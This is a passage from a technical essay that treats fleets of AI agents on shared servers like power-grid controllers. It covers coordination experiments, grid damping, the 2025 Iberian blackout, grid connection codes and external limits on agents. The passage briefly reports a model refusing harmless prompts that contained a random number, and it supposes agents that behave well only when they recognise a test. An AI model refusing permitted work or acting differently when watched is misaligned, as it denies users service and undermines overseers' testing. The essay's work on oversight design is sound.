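Unique identifiers can also cause trouble if they share a common part. One widely used type begins with its creation time, which puts identifiers created in 2026 very low in the range. When four agents had identifiers of this type from the same millisecond, nearly all fell below the threshold. Participation rose to 95% for Sol and 93% for Gemini, nearly three times the target. Simple counters from 1 to 4 also failed, because Sol's third agent always joined and its second almost never did.

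Asking agents to choose at random helped only partly. The researchers told each agent to join with a probability of one third, independently of the others. Groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous 61% of the time for Sol and 69% for Gemini, compared with the 18% and 40% expected from independent choices. Without an identifier, the same instruction led Sol to join in only 3% of cases and Gemini in none. Calling the shared field a record identifier instead of an agent identifier reduced Sol's agreement to 59% and made Gemini mostly stop participating.

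Private random numbers worked far better. When the prompt gave each agent its own number between 0 and 1, all three models tested joined if and only if the number was below one third, in all 768 answers. The prompt did not tell them to use the number that way.

None of these groups had to choose a waiting time. But a model that gives the same yes or no when given the same job number might also give the same number of minutes, and agents told to wait for a random period would then all wait the same length of time.

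### Sixteen jobs and two servers

In the participation task, a good outcome depended on reaching a stated target. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) used a more ordinary situation in which each agent had only to finish its own job. Sixteen agents shared two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B two, and any agent whose job was rejected had to try again.

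In one version, agents running GPT-6 Luna saw how many requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round. All 16 first chose server A, which completed six jobs. The ten rejected agents then all switched to server B, which had been idle and completed two, and the remaining eight all returned to A. All 12 groups followed this sequence, which left two jobs for a fourth round, although using both servers fully would have finished all 16 jobs in two rounds. When the researchers hid the counts, most of the rejected agents tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

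The researchers then examined a single decision. Server A had failed and recovered, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed it as unavailable. Nine agents had one round left, and all of them knew from a record of a successful request that A was working again. The best division would have completed eight jobs, for example with seven agents choosing A and two choosing B. If each agent had independently chosen A with the best possible probability, about 74%, they would have completed 7.40 jobs on average.

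Four of the five models sent nearly every agent to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent most of its agents to the smaller B and completed fewer than five. Each agent that chose A reasoned sensibly from correct information, but B then went unused while A rejected three jobs. Telling Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 that nine agents were competing did not solve the problem.

To test whether differences between agents would help, Ezaki and colleagues added a random number to each prompt without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents had the same number, and in others each had a different one. Both arrangements used the same 24 numbers equally often, so they differed only in how the prompts were grouped. The table gives the average number of jobs completed in the final round.

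| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Giving agents different numbers brought Sol and Gemini close to the benchmark for independent choices. The overall share of requests to A barely changed. Sol's agents chose A 160 times out of 216 with a shared number and 158 times with different numbers. But with a shared number, whole groups switched to B together, and Sol did worse than with no number.

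Haiku ignored the random numbers, and Luna almost ignored them. In a related test, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer a third of the prompts that contained a random number. A model's use of random numbers therefore needs to be measured, like its response to the wording of a report. The measurement may also become outdated, because some models' response rates changed between test dates even though the prompts were identical.

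Crowding matters only when capacity is short. When six jobs were waiting instead of nine, or when the agents had a second round, nearly all the Haiku and Luna agents still chose A, and they finished every job that could be finished. An operator should compare the number of simultaneous requests with the number the server can process before the deadline, rather than treat every unanimous choice as a fault.

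### Drawing the delay outside the model

These results confirm that the random draw should come from ordinary software outside the model. Supplying a private number is the smallest change, and it was enough for Sol and Gemini. An explicit rule for using the number is more reliable but not certain to work. Ezaki and colleagues told agents with a number below 0.22 to use B and the rest to use A. Sol and Haiku followed this rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. A partial rule, which covered only the agents with low numbers and left the others free to choose, helped Haiku but reduced Luna's average from 6.25 to 5.25, because too many of Luna's free agents also chose B. Luna did no better with the complete rule than with the partial one.

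The model doesn't need to see the length of a random delay. A program can draw it, hold the agent back for that long, and then show the agent the latest report. The model still decides what to do, but it can't misread, ignore or refuse the delay. If the provider runs this program at the entrance to its servers, an agent's owner can't skip the wait to get ahead of the others either.

If the program derives its random numbers from the time of the report or from a job number that several agents share, it recreates the shared-identifier problem in ordinary code. It should also draw a new delay each time, as the British chargers do, so the same agents don't always respond last.

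Independent draws still leave some bunching in a small fleet. With nine agents, this bunching is why even perfect obedience to the rule fell short of eight jobs. A provider that can see every waiting job could use both servers fully by assigning seven jobs to A and two to B. It would need a current list of the jobs and an accurate figure for each server's capacity, but in the recovery test the official report was wrong about A.

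## Detecting a growing oscillation and stopping it

Keeping the gain low and spreading out responses still depend on estimates of how the controllers behave, and those estimates can be wrong or go out of date. Grid operators therefore also watch the running grid for oscillations and prepare ways to stop them. They may have very little time to act. On 10 August 1996, the power flowing between Oregon and California began to swing about once every four seconds. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) describes how the swings grew from about 25 to 1,600 megawatts in roughly seventy seconds and caused a blackout across the western grid.

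### How quickly a swing fades

Engineers measure how quickly a swing fades with the damping ratio, $\zeta$. After a small disturbance, a quantity such as the power on a line swings around its usual value:

$$x(t) = A\,e^{-\zeta\omega t}\cos\!\left(\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}\;\omega t\right)$$

Here $x$ is the deviation, $A$ is its size at the start, and $\omega$ sets the pace of the swing. The size of each peak compared with the one before depends only on the damping ratio:

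$$\frac{\text{next peak}}{\text{this peak}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{-2\pi\zeta}{\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}\right)$$

| Damping ratio | Each peak, compared with the last | A 100-megawatt swing, ten swings later |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 0.2 MW |
| 5% | 73% | 4 MW |
| 3% | 83% | 15 MW |
| 0 | 100% | 100 MW |
| −4% | 129% | about 1,240 MW |

A swing stays the same size when its damping ratio is zero and grows when the ratio is negative. If the 1996 swings grew at a steady rate, each was about 27% larger than the last, which corresponds to a damping ratio of about −4%.

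A damping ratio below 5% usually warrants investigation, and one below 3% probably requires action, according to NERC's *Recommended Oscillation Analysis for Monitoring and Mitigation Reference Document* (2021). The thresholds need a margin because the next failure can reduce damping. Recordings from 1996 show that the loss of two transmission lines cut the damping ratio from about 8% to 2%. A drop of that size would make a grid that started at 5% unstable.

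### Measuring distant places at the same instant

Operators use phasor measurement units to track a four-second swing, because a control-room computer that reads the grid every 4 to 10 seconds can't follow it. These units record voltage, current and frequency many times a second and stamp each reading with the time from a satellite clock, so a computer can line up readings from opposite ends of a grid.

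The alignment matters because the regions in a wide-area swing move in opposite directions, so an average over both may hardly change. Subtracting one region's reading from the other's removes what they have in common and makes the swing easier to see.

Operators can estimate the damping without waiting for a disturbance. Customers constantly switch things on and off, and these small random changes keep every natural swing of the grid slightly in motion. The swings are invisible on a chart, but when a computer splits half an hour of readings into frequencies, they appear as peaks, and a sharp peak means weak damping.

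A longer record gives a better estimate but delays the warning. One commercial program bases its alarms on the last three minutes of data and updates the result every five seconds. It also analyses more than twenty minutes of data for a steadier estimate. To limit false alarms, NERC suggests a first alarm when the energy of a swing is three standard deviations above its usual average, and a more serious one at four. It recommends at least three months of recordings to establish what is usual.

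An alarm also needs a prepared response. The Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the grid in the north-western United States, installed its oscillation detector in 2013 but had no operating procedures for it until 2016. The French grid operator RTE has live alarms for weak damping and responds by adjusting the power flow between France and Spain (Ghimire, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2026, *Operational Experience with Synchrophasor-Based Oscillation Monitoring at RTE France*).

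### One faulty device or a weakly damped grid

Some oscillations persist because a single device keeps driving them, such as a steam valve that opens and closes in a regular cycle. Engineers call these forced oscillations and stop them by finding the device and either switching it off or changing how it runs. Other oscillations persist because the grid as a whole has too little damping, so operators have to reduce the power flowing between regions, connect more lines, or retune the generators' controls.

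A forced oscillation and one caused by a lack of damping can look alike, because monitoring software may report a damping ratio near zero for both. A forced oscillation often also has swings at multiples of its main frequency, such as 0.75 and 1.25 hertz alongside 0.25. If the damping fell gradually beforehand while the grid was under stress, a lack of damping is the more likely cause.

A forced oscillation may also be largest far from its source. On 11 January 2019, a plant in Florida produced swings at 0.25 hertz, the frequency of one of the eastern US grid's natural swings. The north-east swung more strongly than Florida, even though that natural swing was well damped. More damping would have reduced the distant swings, but they would have continued until someone dealt with the plant. New England's grid operator locates such sources by tracing the flow of oscillation energy back through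 the network, and by 2021 its software had processed more than 1,000 events.

When the grid lacks damping, the benefit of adding a line depends on how much power is flowing. In a standard four-generator model, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues increased the number of parallel lines between two regions from two to four. This raised the damping ratio from 2.4% to 6.2% when the flow was heavy, but only from 4.9% to 5.3% when it was light. It also matters which line is changed. In a model of the 1996 grid, removing either of two lines between Oregon and California left a damping ratio of about 2%, while removing the third lowered it to −4%.

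### Stabilisers, and why their timing matters

A power system stabiliser is a small controller, attached to a large generator's voltage regulator, that adds damping automatically. When the generator runs faster than usual during a swing, the stabiliser adjusts the voltage so that the generator delivers slightly more power, which slows it down. When the generator runs slower, it delivers slightly less. Unlike a governor, which responds to a lasting change in frequency, a stabiliser responds only while the speed is swinging.

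The generator's voltage takes a moment to change, so engineers must tune the stabiliser to compensate for the delay. A badly tuned one can push at the wrong point in the swing, and NERC lists incorrect stabiliser settings among the possible causes of forced oscillations. A stabiliser can also fail without anyone noticing. NASPI (2011), a North American group that promotes synchronised measurements, reports that monitoring at the Tennessee Valley Authority revealed one that was switched on but had no effect because of a faulty circuit board.

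A cloud provider could try the same approach on servers. Suppose AI agents respond to a report that is one round old, and the provider's own software also moves jobs to cancel a fraction $h$ of the latest change in load:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,x_{t-1} - h\,(x_t - x_{t-1})$$

Without the software, the limit on the agents' gain $k$ is 1. If the software cancels a fraction $h$ of each change, with $h$ between 0 and 1, the limit rises to $1+h$, so cancelling half of each change allows a gain of up to 1.5. This requires the software to see the current load. If its reading is also one round old, the limit drops to $1-h^2$, which is lower than without the software. Cancelling half of each change then allows a gain of only up to 0.75.

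### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 cut off power to more than 50 million people. It began with two oscillations. Operators stopped both, but their countermeasures raised the voltage. About ten minutes after the second oscillation ended, a rapid rise in voltage disconnected one power station after another. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) summarises the findings of the final report, which a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators published in March 2026.

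The first oscillation, at 0.63 hertz, lasted from 12:03 to 12:08 and mainly affected Spain and Portugal. The panel classified it as a forced oscillation that came from power converters, the electronics that connect solar panels, batteries and some long-distance lines to the grid. Bialek blames faulty controls at one unnamed solar plant. In *Modern system, modern rules*, a comment for the think tank Agora Energiewende, Kritzinger (2026) argues that converters can cause such oscillations by reacting to one another even if none is faulty, and that the panel did not fully resolve which devices were involved. The distinction between a faulty device and a problem of the whole system may therefore be less clear on a grid with many converters.

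The second oscillation, at about 0.2 hertz, lasted from 12:19 to 12:22. It was a well-known natural swing of the European grid, in which Iberia moves against the east. Some large power stations had no stabilisers and others provided too little damping.

Operators in Spain and France responded to the oscillations by reducing Spanish exports, reconnecting transmission lines in Spain and switching a direct-current link between the two countries to a fixed power flow. The damping ratio rose from near zero to about 6% for the first oscillation and 4% for the second. Because the operators took several measures together, these figures don't show how much each one contributed.

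The side effect came from reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering energy to customers. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Transmission lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded. Connecting more lines and exporting less reduced the load on each line, so the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had been low during the oscillations.

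At 12:32 the oscillations were gone and the voltage on the main grid was still within limits. The collapse took less than a minute and a half. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
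| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link disconnects, and the grid collapses |

Spanish rules had renewable plants absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they absorbed less when they produced less. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that the 500-megawatt reduction removed about 100 megavars of absorption (a megavar is the unit of reactive power that corresponds to a megawatt). The Granada plants had been absorbing another 165 megavars. Each disconnection raised the voltage at the remaining plants, and some of those then disconnected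 too. As in the second Virginia data-centre event, protective equipment caused a cascade, but this one continued until the grid failed.

Voltage control was the central problem. In the panel's simulations, more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Several conventional power stations had provided less voltage support than the rules required. At 12:32, only about 58% of the shunt reactors' capacity was connected. Staff had to connect the rest by hand, which was too slow for the final seconds.

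The highest voltage allowed on the grid was also at or near the level at which plants could disconnect. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, whereas the usual European limit is 420. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, and some had protective settings below the required level. Just before the transformer near Granada disconnected, the main grid there was at only 417.9 kilovolts. The transformer's protective relay measured the voltage on the plants' side, but the control room's reading covered only the main grid. The panel could not establish why most of the later plants disconnected, though at least ten disconnections broke the rules, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026).

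The dangerous feedback in the blackout ran through the voltage and the power stations' protective equipment, not through customers who overreacted to a price or to the frequency. The blackout is therefore poor evidence against demand response, such as smart chargers or flexible appliances. But it does show how measures that successfully stop an oscillation can use up a different safety margin.

The panel recommended that renewable plants adjust their reactive power to the voltage wherever possible, that shunt reactors switch automatically, and that Spain adopt the European voltage limits. It also recommended that grid operators agree on a minimum level of damping, improve their early warnings, and check generators' protective settings after every unexpected disconnection. It said small solar installations should be able to stay connected through short periods of high voltage. The technology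 for these changes already exists, but the recommendations are voluntary.

### Disconnecting customers in stages

When a grid runs short of power and its reserves can't stop the frequency from falling, automatic relays disconnect customers in stages to avoid overcorrecting. Suppose the grid is short by 8% of demand, and the relays disconnect 5% of demand at 49 hertz and another 5% at 48.8. The first stage leaves a shortage of 3%, so the frequency falls more slowly. The second leaves a surplus of 2%, and the frequency starts to recover. If the relays instead disconnected 40% of demand at 49 hertz, they would turn the shortage into a surplus of 32%.

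The Iberian load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. It responds to low frequency, and high voltage was already disconnecting power stations by the time the frequency fell. Disconnecting customers also removes equipment that absorbs reactive power and leaves the lines more lightly loaded. According to Bialek, the load shedding therefore raised the voltage further and contributed to more disconnections. More inertia would not have kept Iberia in step with the rest of Europe either, according to the panel's simulations.

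Load shedding can also fail when the shortage of generation is too large. On 4 July 2025, an overloaded line in the Czech Republic disconnected, and the area around it soon lost its remaining connections to the grid. Generation in the area fell so far short of demand that load shedding could not prevent an immediate collapse, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026).

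Protective devices need to be coordinated because each one protects a single site or responds to a single measurement, but its action changes conditions for all the others. Power stations have to stay connected when the frequency falls low enough to trigger load shedding, or they will worsen the shortage that load shedding is meant to correct. Germany's plants that were set to disconnect at 49.5 hertz would have shut off too early, because the first stage of load shedding is at 49 hertz. Load shedding can also worsen a shortage if it cuts off a neighbourhood whose rooftop solar panels are supplying power to the grid. The Iberian panel recommended relays that detect this and leave such neighbourhoods connected.

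### What to record about a fleet of AI agents

For AI agents that share servers, the equivalent of synchronised measurements is a record of each server's load, the report each agent read, and the times when the agent read it and acted. All these times must come from the same clock. The total load isn't enough, because it can stay constant during an oscillation. In the two-road game, the total was always 50 drivers, even when nearly all of them changed roads every morning. The difference between the numbers of drivers on the two roads showed the oscillation, just as the difference between measurements from two regions does on a grid.

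If agents act once a minute on a report that is two rounds old, an oscillation near the stability limit has a period of about ten minutes, so ten-minute averages would hide it almost completely.

An alarm could use the damping ratio, but the grid's thresholds would probably be too low. In the server loop with a two-round delay, the ceiling on the fleet's gain is 0.618. These are the damping ratios at lower gains:

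| Fleet's gain | Damping ratio | Growth in the fleet before swings stop fading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.309 | 39% | 100% |
| 0.419 | 20% | 48% |
| 0.556 | 5% | 11% |

An alarm set at 5% damping would leave room for only 11% more agents, and a fleet can grow by that much in a day. An alarm at 20%, where each peak is about 28% of the one before, would give the operator more time to respond. These figures assume that the agents respond in proportion to the gap. If each agent responds fully or not at all, the swings may settle at a constant size, so the operator also needs an alarm for any large swing that lasts.

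Estimating the damping from ordinary fluctuations would take much longer for a fleet of agents than for a grid. Half an hour of grid data contains about 630 swings at 0.35 hertz. A fleet whose swings each last ten minutes would need more than four days to produce as many. NERC recommends three months of data for setting alarms, which may be impossible to collect if the agents' owners change models or instructions every few weeks. An operator could get a faster answer by adding a small wave to the report and measuring the response, as in the Nyquist test.

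Providers would also have to share their findings, because the agents that make the load on one provider's servers swing may be reacting to a report from another provider, much as the plant in Florida caused larger swings in the north-east. A forced oscillation is also possible, for example if one company's program submits a large batch of jobs every ten minutes. Slowing every agent would not stop it, so the operator should look for a single source first.

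### Slowing the agents down, then restarting them

If the swings come from the agents' shared response, the provider has to weaken that response rather than cut the load. Suppose the fleet's gain is 0.8, above the ceiling of 0.618. The provider's software could first accept each request to move a job with a probability of one half, which lowers the gain to 0.4. If the swings still don't fade, it could reduce the probability to one quarter, which lowers the gain to 0.2. As a last resort, it could refuse all moves. The gap between servers would then stay constant until the provider assigned the jobs itself.

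The software should refuse the excess moves rather than queue them. Holding each move for two rounds would double the delay to four rounds and lower the ceiling on the gain to 0.347, so even a gain of 0.4 would be too high. Each refusal also has to include an instruction to wait for the next report, because an agent that retries immediately may cancel the effect of the limit. Like the random delay, this limit belongs at the entrance to the provider's servers, where agents can't bypass it.

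A real shortage, when the servers have more work than they can finish, calls for a different response. The provider can pause the least urgent jobs in stages, as a grid operator disconnects customers. But rejected jobs may move to another provider and overload it, so the provider needs to plan for the effect on other services. The first stage could also make many agents leave at once if they count refusals as failures, as data centres disconnected from the grid in July 2024 after counting voltage dips.

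The provider also has to restart in stages. In the example, allowing every move again would return the gain to 0.8, and the swings would come back. The provider first has to fix the cause, for instance by shortening the delay or changing the report. It can then allow a quarter of the moves, wait for at least one full swing, or about ten rounds, and allow more only if the swings keep fading. If jobs have piled up, they have to return slowly enough for the servers' spare capacity to handle them.

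Restoring the Iberian grid took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. Several attempts to restart regions from their own power stations failed, and engineers had to reconnect those regions from neighbouring areas. Some local operators and power stations lost voice communications. The panel recommended realistic restart tests every three years and communications that work for at least 24 hours without the public networks. A cloud provider would similarly need a way to send stop and restart instructions without relying on the overloaded servers.

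The experiments with AI agents provide little evidence about such a plan. The closest is the two-road game, where changing the broadcast partway through first moved the lasting jam to the other road and then broke it up. An operator can therefore change how a running fleet responds by changing the broadcast. But the researchers had chosen the day of the change in advance, so no alarm triggered it. Itkin's experiments compared correction delays that stayed fixed throughout each run, and they did not include a slowdown either.

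To test this directly, researchers would let agents oscillate in response to a shared signal, use software to detect the swings from the live record, and tighten limits on the agents' response in stages. They would then lift the limits and measure whether the swings returned. They would also need runs without oscillation to count false alarms, and runs in which some agents ignore the limits.

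## Testing controllers before they join, and whether the result lasts for AI agents

Keeping an unsuitable controller off a grid is easier than finding it during an oscillation, so grid codes use stability calculations to set requirements for each owner. If a calculation shows how steeply and how late the whole grid's controllers may respond, the code sets a permitted range of slopes and a maximum delay for each generator. The owner then has to show that the equipment stays within those limits.

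### From a calculation to an obligation

Europe's current connection code for generators, Regulation 2016/631, first requires a generator to follow a response curve, reducing its output as the frequency rises above a threshold. The national grid operator sets this threshold between 50.2 and 50.5 hertz. The droop, which is the percentage rise in frequency past the threshold that would call for a cut equal to the generator's full power, must be between 2% and 12%. For example, if the threshold is 50.2 hertz and the droop is 5%, a frequency of 50.7 hertz is 0.5 hertz past the threshold, or 1% of 50, so the generator must cut its output by a fifth of its full power. If it takes more than two seconds to start responding, its owner must justify the delay.

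Because engineers can't raise a whole continent's grid frequency to 50.7 hertz to test one solar inverter, they simulate the change. They connect the inverter to a laboratory supply whose frequency they control, or feed its controller an artificial reading, and record what it does. For mass-produced equipment, a laboratory can run a type test, in which it tests a sample and issues a certificate that covers every unit of the same design.

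The owner of a large power station also has to give the grid operator a computer model of it. The operator adds the model to a simulation of the grid and checks how the station behaves during faults and whether it weakens the damping of oscillations. Measurements from the real station then have to match the model, because a wrong model makes the simulation results unreliable.

Commissioning tests take place on site. The operator usually gives permission in stages, first to energise the station's own equipment, then to run for a limited time while the tests continue, and finally to operate permanently. Even then, the owner must tell the operator before making a change that could affect compliance, and the operator can demand new tests after a fault, a modification or a replacement. These checks matter because settings can be wrong without anyone noticing, as some generators' protective settings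 were before the Iberian blackout.

### Europe's demand-response code in 2026

Europe has been preparing a network code for customers who adjust their consumption but had not adopted it by mid-2026. ACER, the EU agency that brings together national energy regulators, sent the European Commission a draft on 7 March 2025. ACER's *Network Code on Demand Response* (2025) still has blanks for the regulation's number and date. According to the Commission's *Targeted Consultation to support the establishment of a new network code*, which has closed, the package would also amend three existing regulations, on balancing, system operation and the connection of electricity users. Europex's *Future Network Code on Demand Response* (2026), published on 16 June by the association of European energy exchanges, still treats the code as future law.

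According to *From Fragmentation to Coordination*, by Pasricha of the Irish network operator ESB Networks, the draft code would simplify prequalification, the process by which a provider shows that its devices can deliver a service. It would also create a common national interface for registering providers and devices. Much of the technical detail would come later, in national rules and EU-wide methods. Pasricha warns that different national rules could recreate the fragmentation the code is meant to remove.

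The code mainly covers access to markets, and its tests would miss part of the feedback loop. Under ACER's *Annex 2* (2025), the proposed changes to the balancing rules, every company that wants to sell balancing services should pass a qualification process. A company that only reacts to the imbalance price isn't selling such a service, so the batteries in the Belgian simulation could cause swings without going through that process, although the ordinary connection rules would still apply to them.

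A draft replacement for the generator code is further along. The vendor Plugchoice reports that public feedback closed on 25 August 2026 with 117 responses, and that the Commission planned to adopt the draft in the last quarter of the year. The general requirements would apply about two years after the new code enters into force. The draft also covers electric cars that feed power back into the grid.

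### Why a fleet of approved devices can still fail

In a laboratory, the test equipment sets the frequency, and the inverter can't change it. On the grid, each inverter's response changes the frequency that all the others measure. So a device test can measure one controller's gain and delay, but it can't show how controllers behave when they affect one another. A certificate also doesn't limit how many units people will buy. In Germany, the rules required solar installations to disconnect at 50.2 hertz, which created a risk that they would disconnect together.

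Grid operators partly fill this gap by simulating many devices together. That is harder with AI agents because, as the two-road game showed, simplified models are poor substitutes for them. An operator would have to run the real agents in groups of realistic size, because adding even one agent can change the outcome. On the simulated ring road, jams occurred occasionally with five language-model drivers and always with six.

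Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) make the same point about agents within a single organisation in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." Agents built on similar models can fail on the same input, and agents that review one another's work may reinforce an error instead of catching it. The paper recommends testing in stages that gradually increase the possible harm, much as a power station gets its permissions in stages.

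Even a full record of each agent's results may not show its effect on the others. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, analyses a market in which a program sets the price by formula and every trade moves it. Some traders follow the herd, buying after a rise and selling after a fall. If such a trader sells half of its maximum holding after each fall, it can suffer at most two large losses in a row, because by then it has sold everything. A test of the trader alone would find only short runs of losses. Yet the more traders follow this rule, the longer the market's falls last, because each fall triggers more selling.

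Volatility, the usual measure of market turbulence, doesn't capture this either. Aldridge compares a market of traders who follow the herd with a market of equally many traders who do the opposite. If their trades move the price as much as ordinary news does, a run of falling prices lasts an average of 6.3 periods in the herding market and 1.2 in the other, even though both markets have exactly the same volatility and trading volume.

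What does distinguish them is how often the price moves in the same direction twice running. If $\beta$ is the traders' effect on the price, $s$ is the typical size of the news and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of error, a count over

$$n \ge 9\left(\frac{s}{\beta}\right)^2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

periods is enough to identify the herd. With an effect as large as the news and a 5% chance of error, that is 27 periods. With an effect a tenth as large, it is about 2,700. The formula assumes that the news itself has no pattern and that the effect is no larger than the news.

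### What the guarantee assumes

A grid operator who relies on tests and calculations is making five assumptions.

| Assumption | How grid operators secure it |
|---|---|
| Each controller's response is known and has a limit | Required curves and type tests |
| The delay is known | A limit on the delay and tests on site |
| All controllers measure the same thing | A common frequency and accurate sensors |
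| Behaviour stays fixed after the test | Notice of changes and repeated tests |
| Somebody can refuse or disconnect a controller | Connection agreements and switches |

None of them holds perfectly on a grid, but all of them are harder to secure for AI agents.

### Can anyone bound a language model's error?

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey systems in which a language model helps to control machines, communication networks or groups of robots. They describe the model's choice of a setting as

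$$\theta = \theta^* + \delta$$

where $\theta^*$ is the ideal setting and $\delta$ is the model's error, including anything it makes up. This treats the error as a disturbance, like a gust of wind acting on an aircraft. If the error has a limit, and the controller that carries out the setting is stable against disturbances, the whole system stays within a limited distance of where it should be.

Suppose a language model chooses the target number of jobs for a group of servers, and an ordinary program closes a fifth of the gap between the current load and that target in each round. If the model's target is never more than 50 jobs off, the load ends up within 50 jobs of the right level, no matter how the error varies from round to round. Without a limit on the model's error, the load could be off by any amount.

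Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem, because each system needs its own limit on the error. They find that no such limit is available in general. A language model may assign equally high probabilities to its right and wrong answers, so those probabilities don't directly give its error rate. The mathematical methods for verifying small neural networks are impractical at the size of a language model. The work Du and Chan review contains almost no stability proofs.

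In some cases, an operator could estimate a limit on errors from experience. A method called conformal prediction uses errors on past cases to set a limit that future errors will exceed only with a chosen probability. This works if future cases resemble past ones, which is doubtful when a growing fleet changes the conditions in which its agents work. Even a small probability may be too high. A model that makes one decision a minute and exceeds the limit 1% of the time will exceed it about 14 times a day.

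A fleet makes the problem worse. If 1,000 agents can each be wrong by one job, a cautious operator has to allow for an error of 1,000 jobs, because shared errors don't average out. An operator can be sure of the limit in advance only when ordinary code enforces it.

### Limits enforced outside the model

This is essentially the repair that Du and Chan propose. The language model works as a slow supervisor that chooses targets or priorities, a conventional controller keeps the system stable, and a filter checks every command before it takes effect. A common kind of filter replaces the model's proposal $u_{\text{model}}$ with the nearest permitted command:

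$$u = \arg\min_{v\,\in\,S}\,(v-u_{\text{model}})^2$$

where $S$ is the set of permitted commands. If an agent may move at most 50 jobs, a proposal to move 30 passes unchanged, and a proposal to move 300 becomes 50.

For a fleet on shared servers, the simplest filter would limit the total number of jobs the agents may move in a round. A fixed limit isn't enough, because agents acting on an old report could still move jobs back and forth in swings of constant size, and confused agents could move 50 jobs in the wrong direction every round.

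A better limit shrinks with the gap. Suppose the provider's code lets the fleet move at most a fraction $k$ of the reported gap in each round, and only in the direction that narrows the gap. The report is $d$ rounds old. When the load crosses its target, agents acting on old reports can keep pushing it the same way for at most $d+1$ rounds, counting the one in which it crosses. None of these pushes can be larger than $k$ times the largest gap in the reports they act on. Therefore

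$$\text{overshoot} \le (d+1)\,k \times \text{largest recent gap}$$

With a delay of two rounds and a limit of one quarter, an overshoot can be at most 75% of the gap before it, so the swings have to shrink. This holds whatever the agents do within the limit, even if their choices change every round, so the operator doesn't need to predict what the language model will do.

To guarantee stability, the limit has to stay below one third at this delay, whereas a fleet with a known, constant gain would be stable up to 0.618. A somewhat higher limit may also be safe, since the calculation assumes the worst case at every step. The code also has to count every agent's moves, because the limit applies to their total.

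The filter also can't make the agents do anything useful. If they move no jobs, the gap remains. A filter of this kind would not have eased the lasting jam in the two-road game. Someone else has to step in when agents react too little, because limits only protect against overreaction.

Drone swarms provide the nearest working examples. In SwarmGPT, a language model proposes positions for a group of drones, and an optimisation program corrects them before the drones fly. Du and Chan consider such combinations the only multi-agent systems in their survey that have a real safety guarantee today. The guarantee covers collisions but not oscillations caused by a shared signal. None of the benchmarks they review measures whether a loop stays stable when the language model makes mistakes.

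When the filter rejects a command, some systems send the plan back to the model with an explanation and ask for another. Du and Chan report that these exchanges often run out of time before the model finds an acceptable plan. For a fleet, each extra attempt would also add delay. The filter can instead change the command to the nearest permitted one, which takes almost no time.

The strongest guarantees come from using the language model only at the design stage. In LLM4PLC, for example, a model writes the program for an industrial controller, and conventional tools verify the program before anyone installs it. The finished controller is ordinary software, so it could undergo a type test like any other. But it lacks the ability to interpret a new situation and adapt, and that ability is presumably why someone wanted an AI agent.

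### A known delay and a common measurement

A language-model agent may answer within two seconds or spend several minutes searching for information first. Du and Chan treat this time as a delay in the control loop. They treat a failed request as a lost message, after which the controller keeps its previous setting. Control engineers have well-developed methods for handling delays and lost messages.

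These methods still need figures for the agents in question, and an average delay isn't enough, because a few slow rounds can use up the delay margin. Ordinary code can also set a deadline here. The provider could number each congestion report, require every request to include the number of the report it is based on, and refuse the request if that report is more than two rounds old. The operator could then calculate the limit for a two-round delay without knowing how long each agent takes.

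Numbered reports would also show whether the agents have read the same thing, but not whether they have understood it in the same way, since a language model's response can depend on the wording. A grid code can limit a frequency sensor's error to a set number of millihertz, but an agent's misreading of a report has no comparable unit. An agent may also act on its memory, its owner's instructions or a message from another agent, none of which the provider can see.

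### Behaviour that changes without an update

The duty to retest after a change works only if the owner knows that something has changed. For an AI agent, a change might be a new model version, a revised prompt, an extra tool or a memory that has grown since the test. The owner may not have made the change, as the shifts between test dates in the server experiments suggest. A provider could test agents automatically every day instead of waiting for owners to report changes. It should hide the tests among real reports, since an agent that could recognise them might behave well only during tests.

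Daily tests of single agents would miss another kind of change, in which the agent stays the same but its best course of action depends on what the others do. Aldridge's market shows how this can happen. Besides the herd-followers, it has traders who only want to make money. Each can ride with the herd, lean against it or stay out. A ride means buying after a rise or selling after a fall and closing the position one period later. Its expected profit is

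$$\lambda h q - \kappa$$

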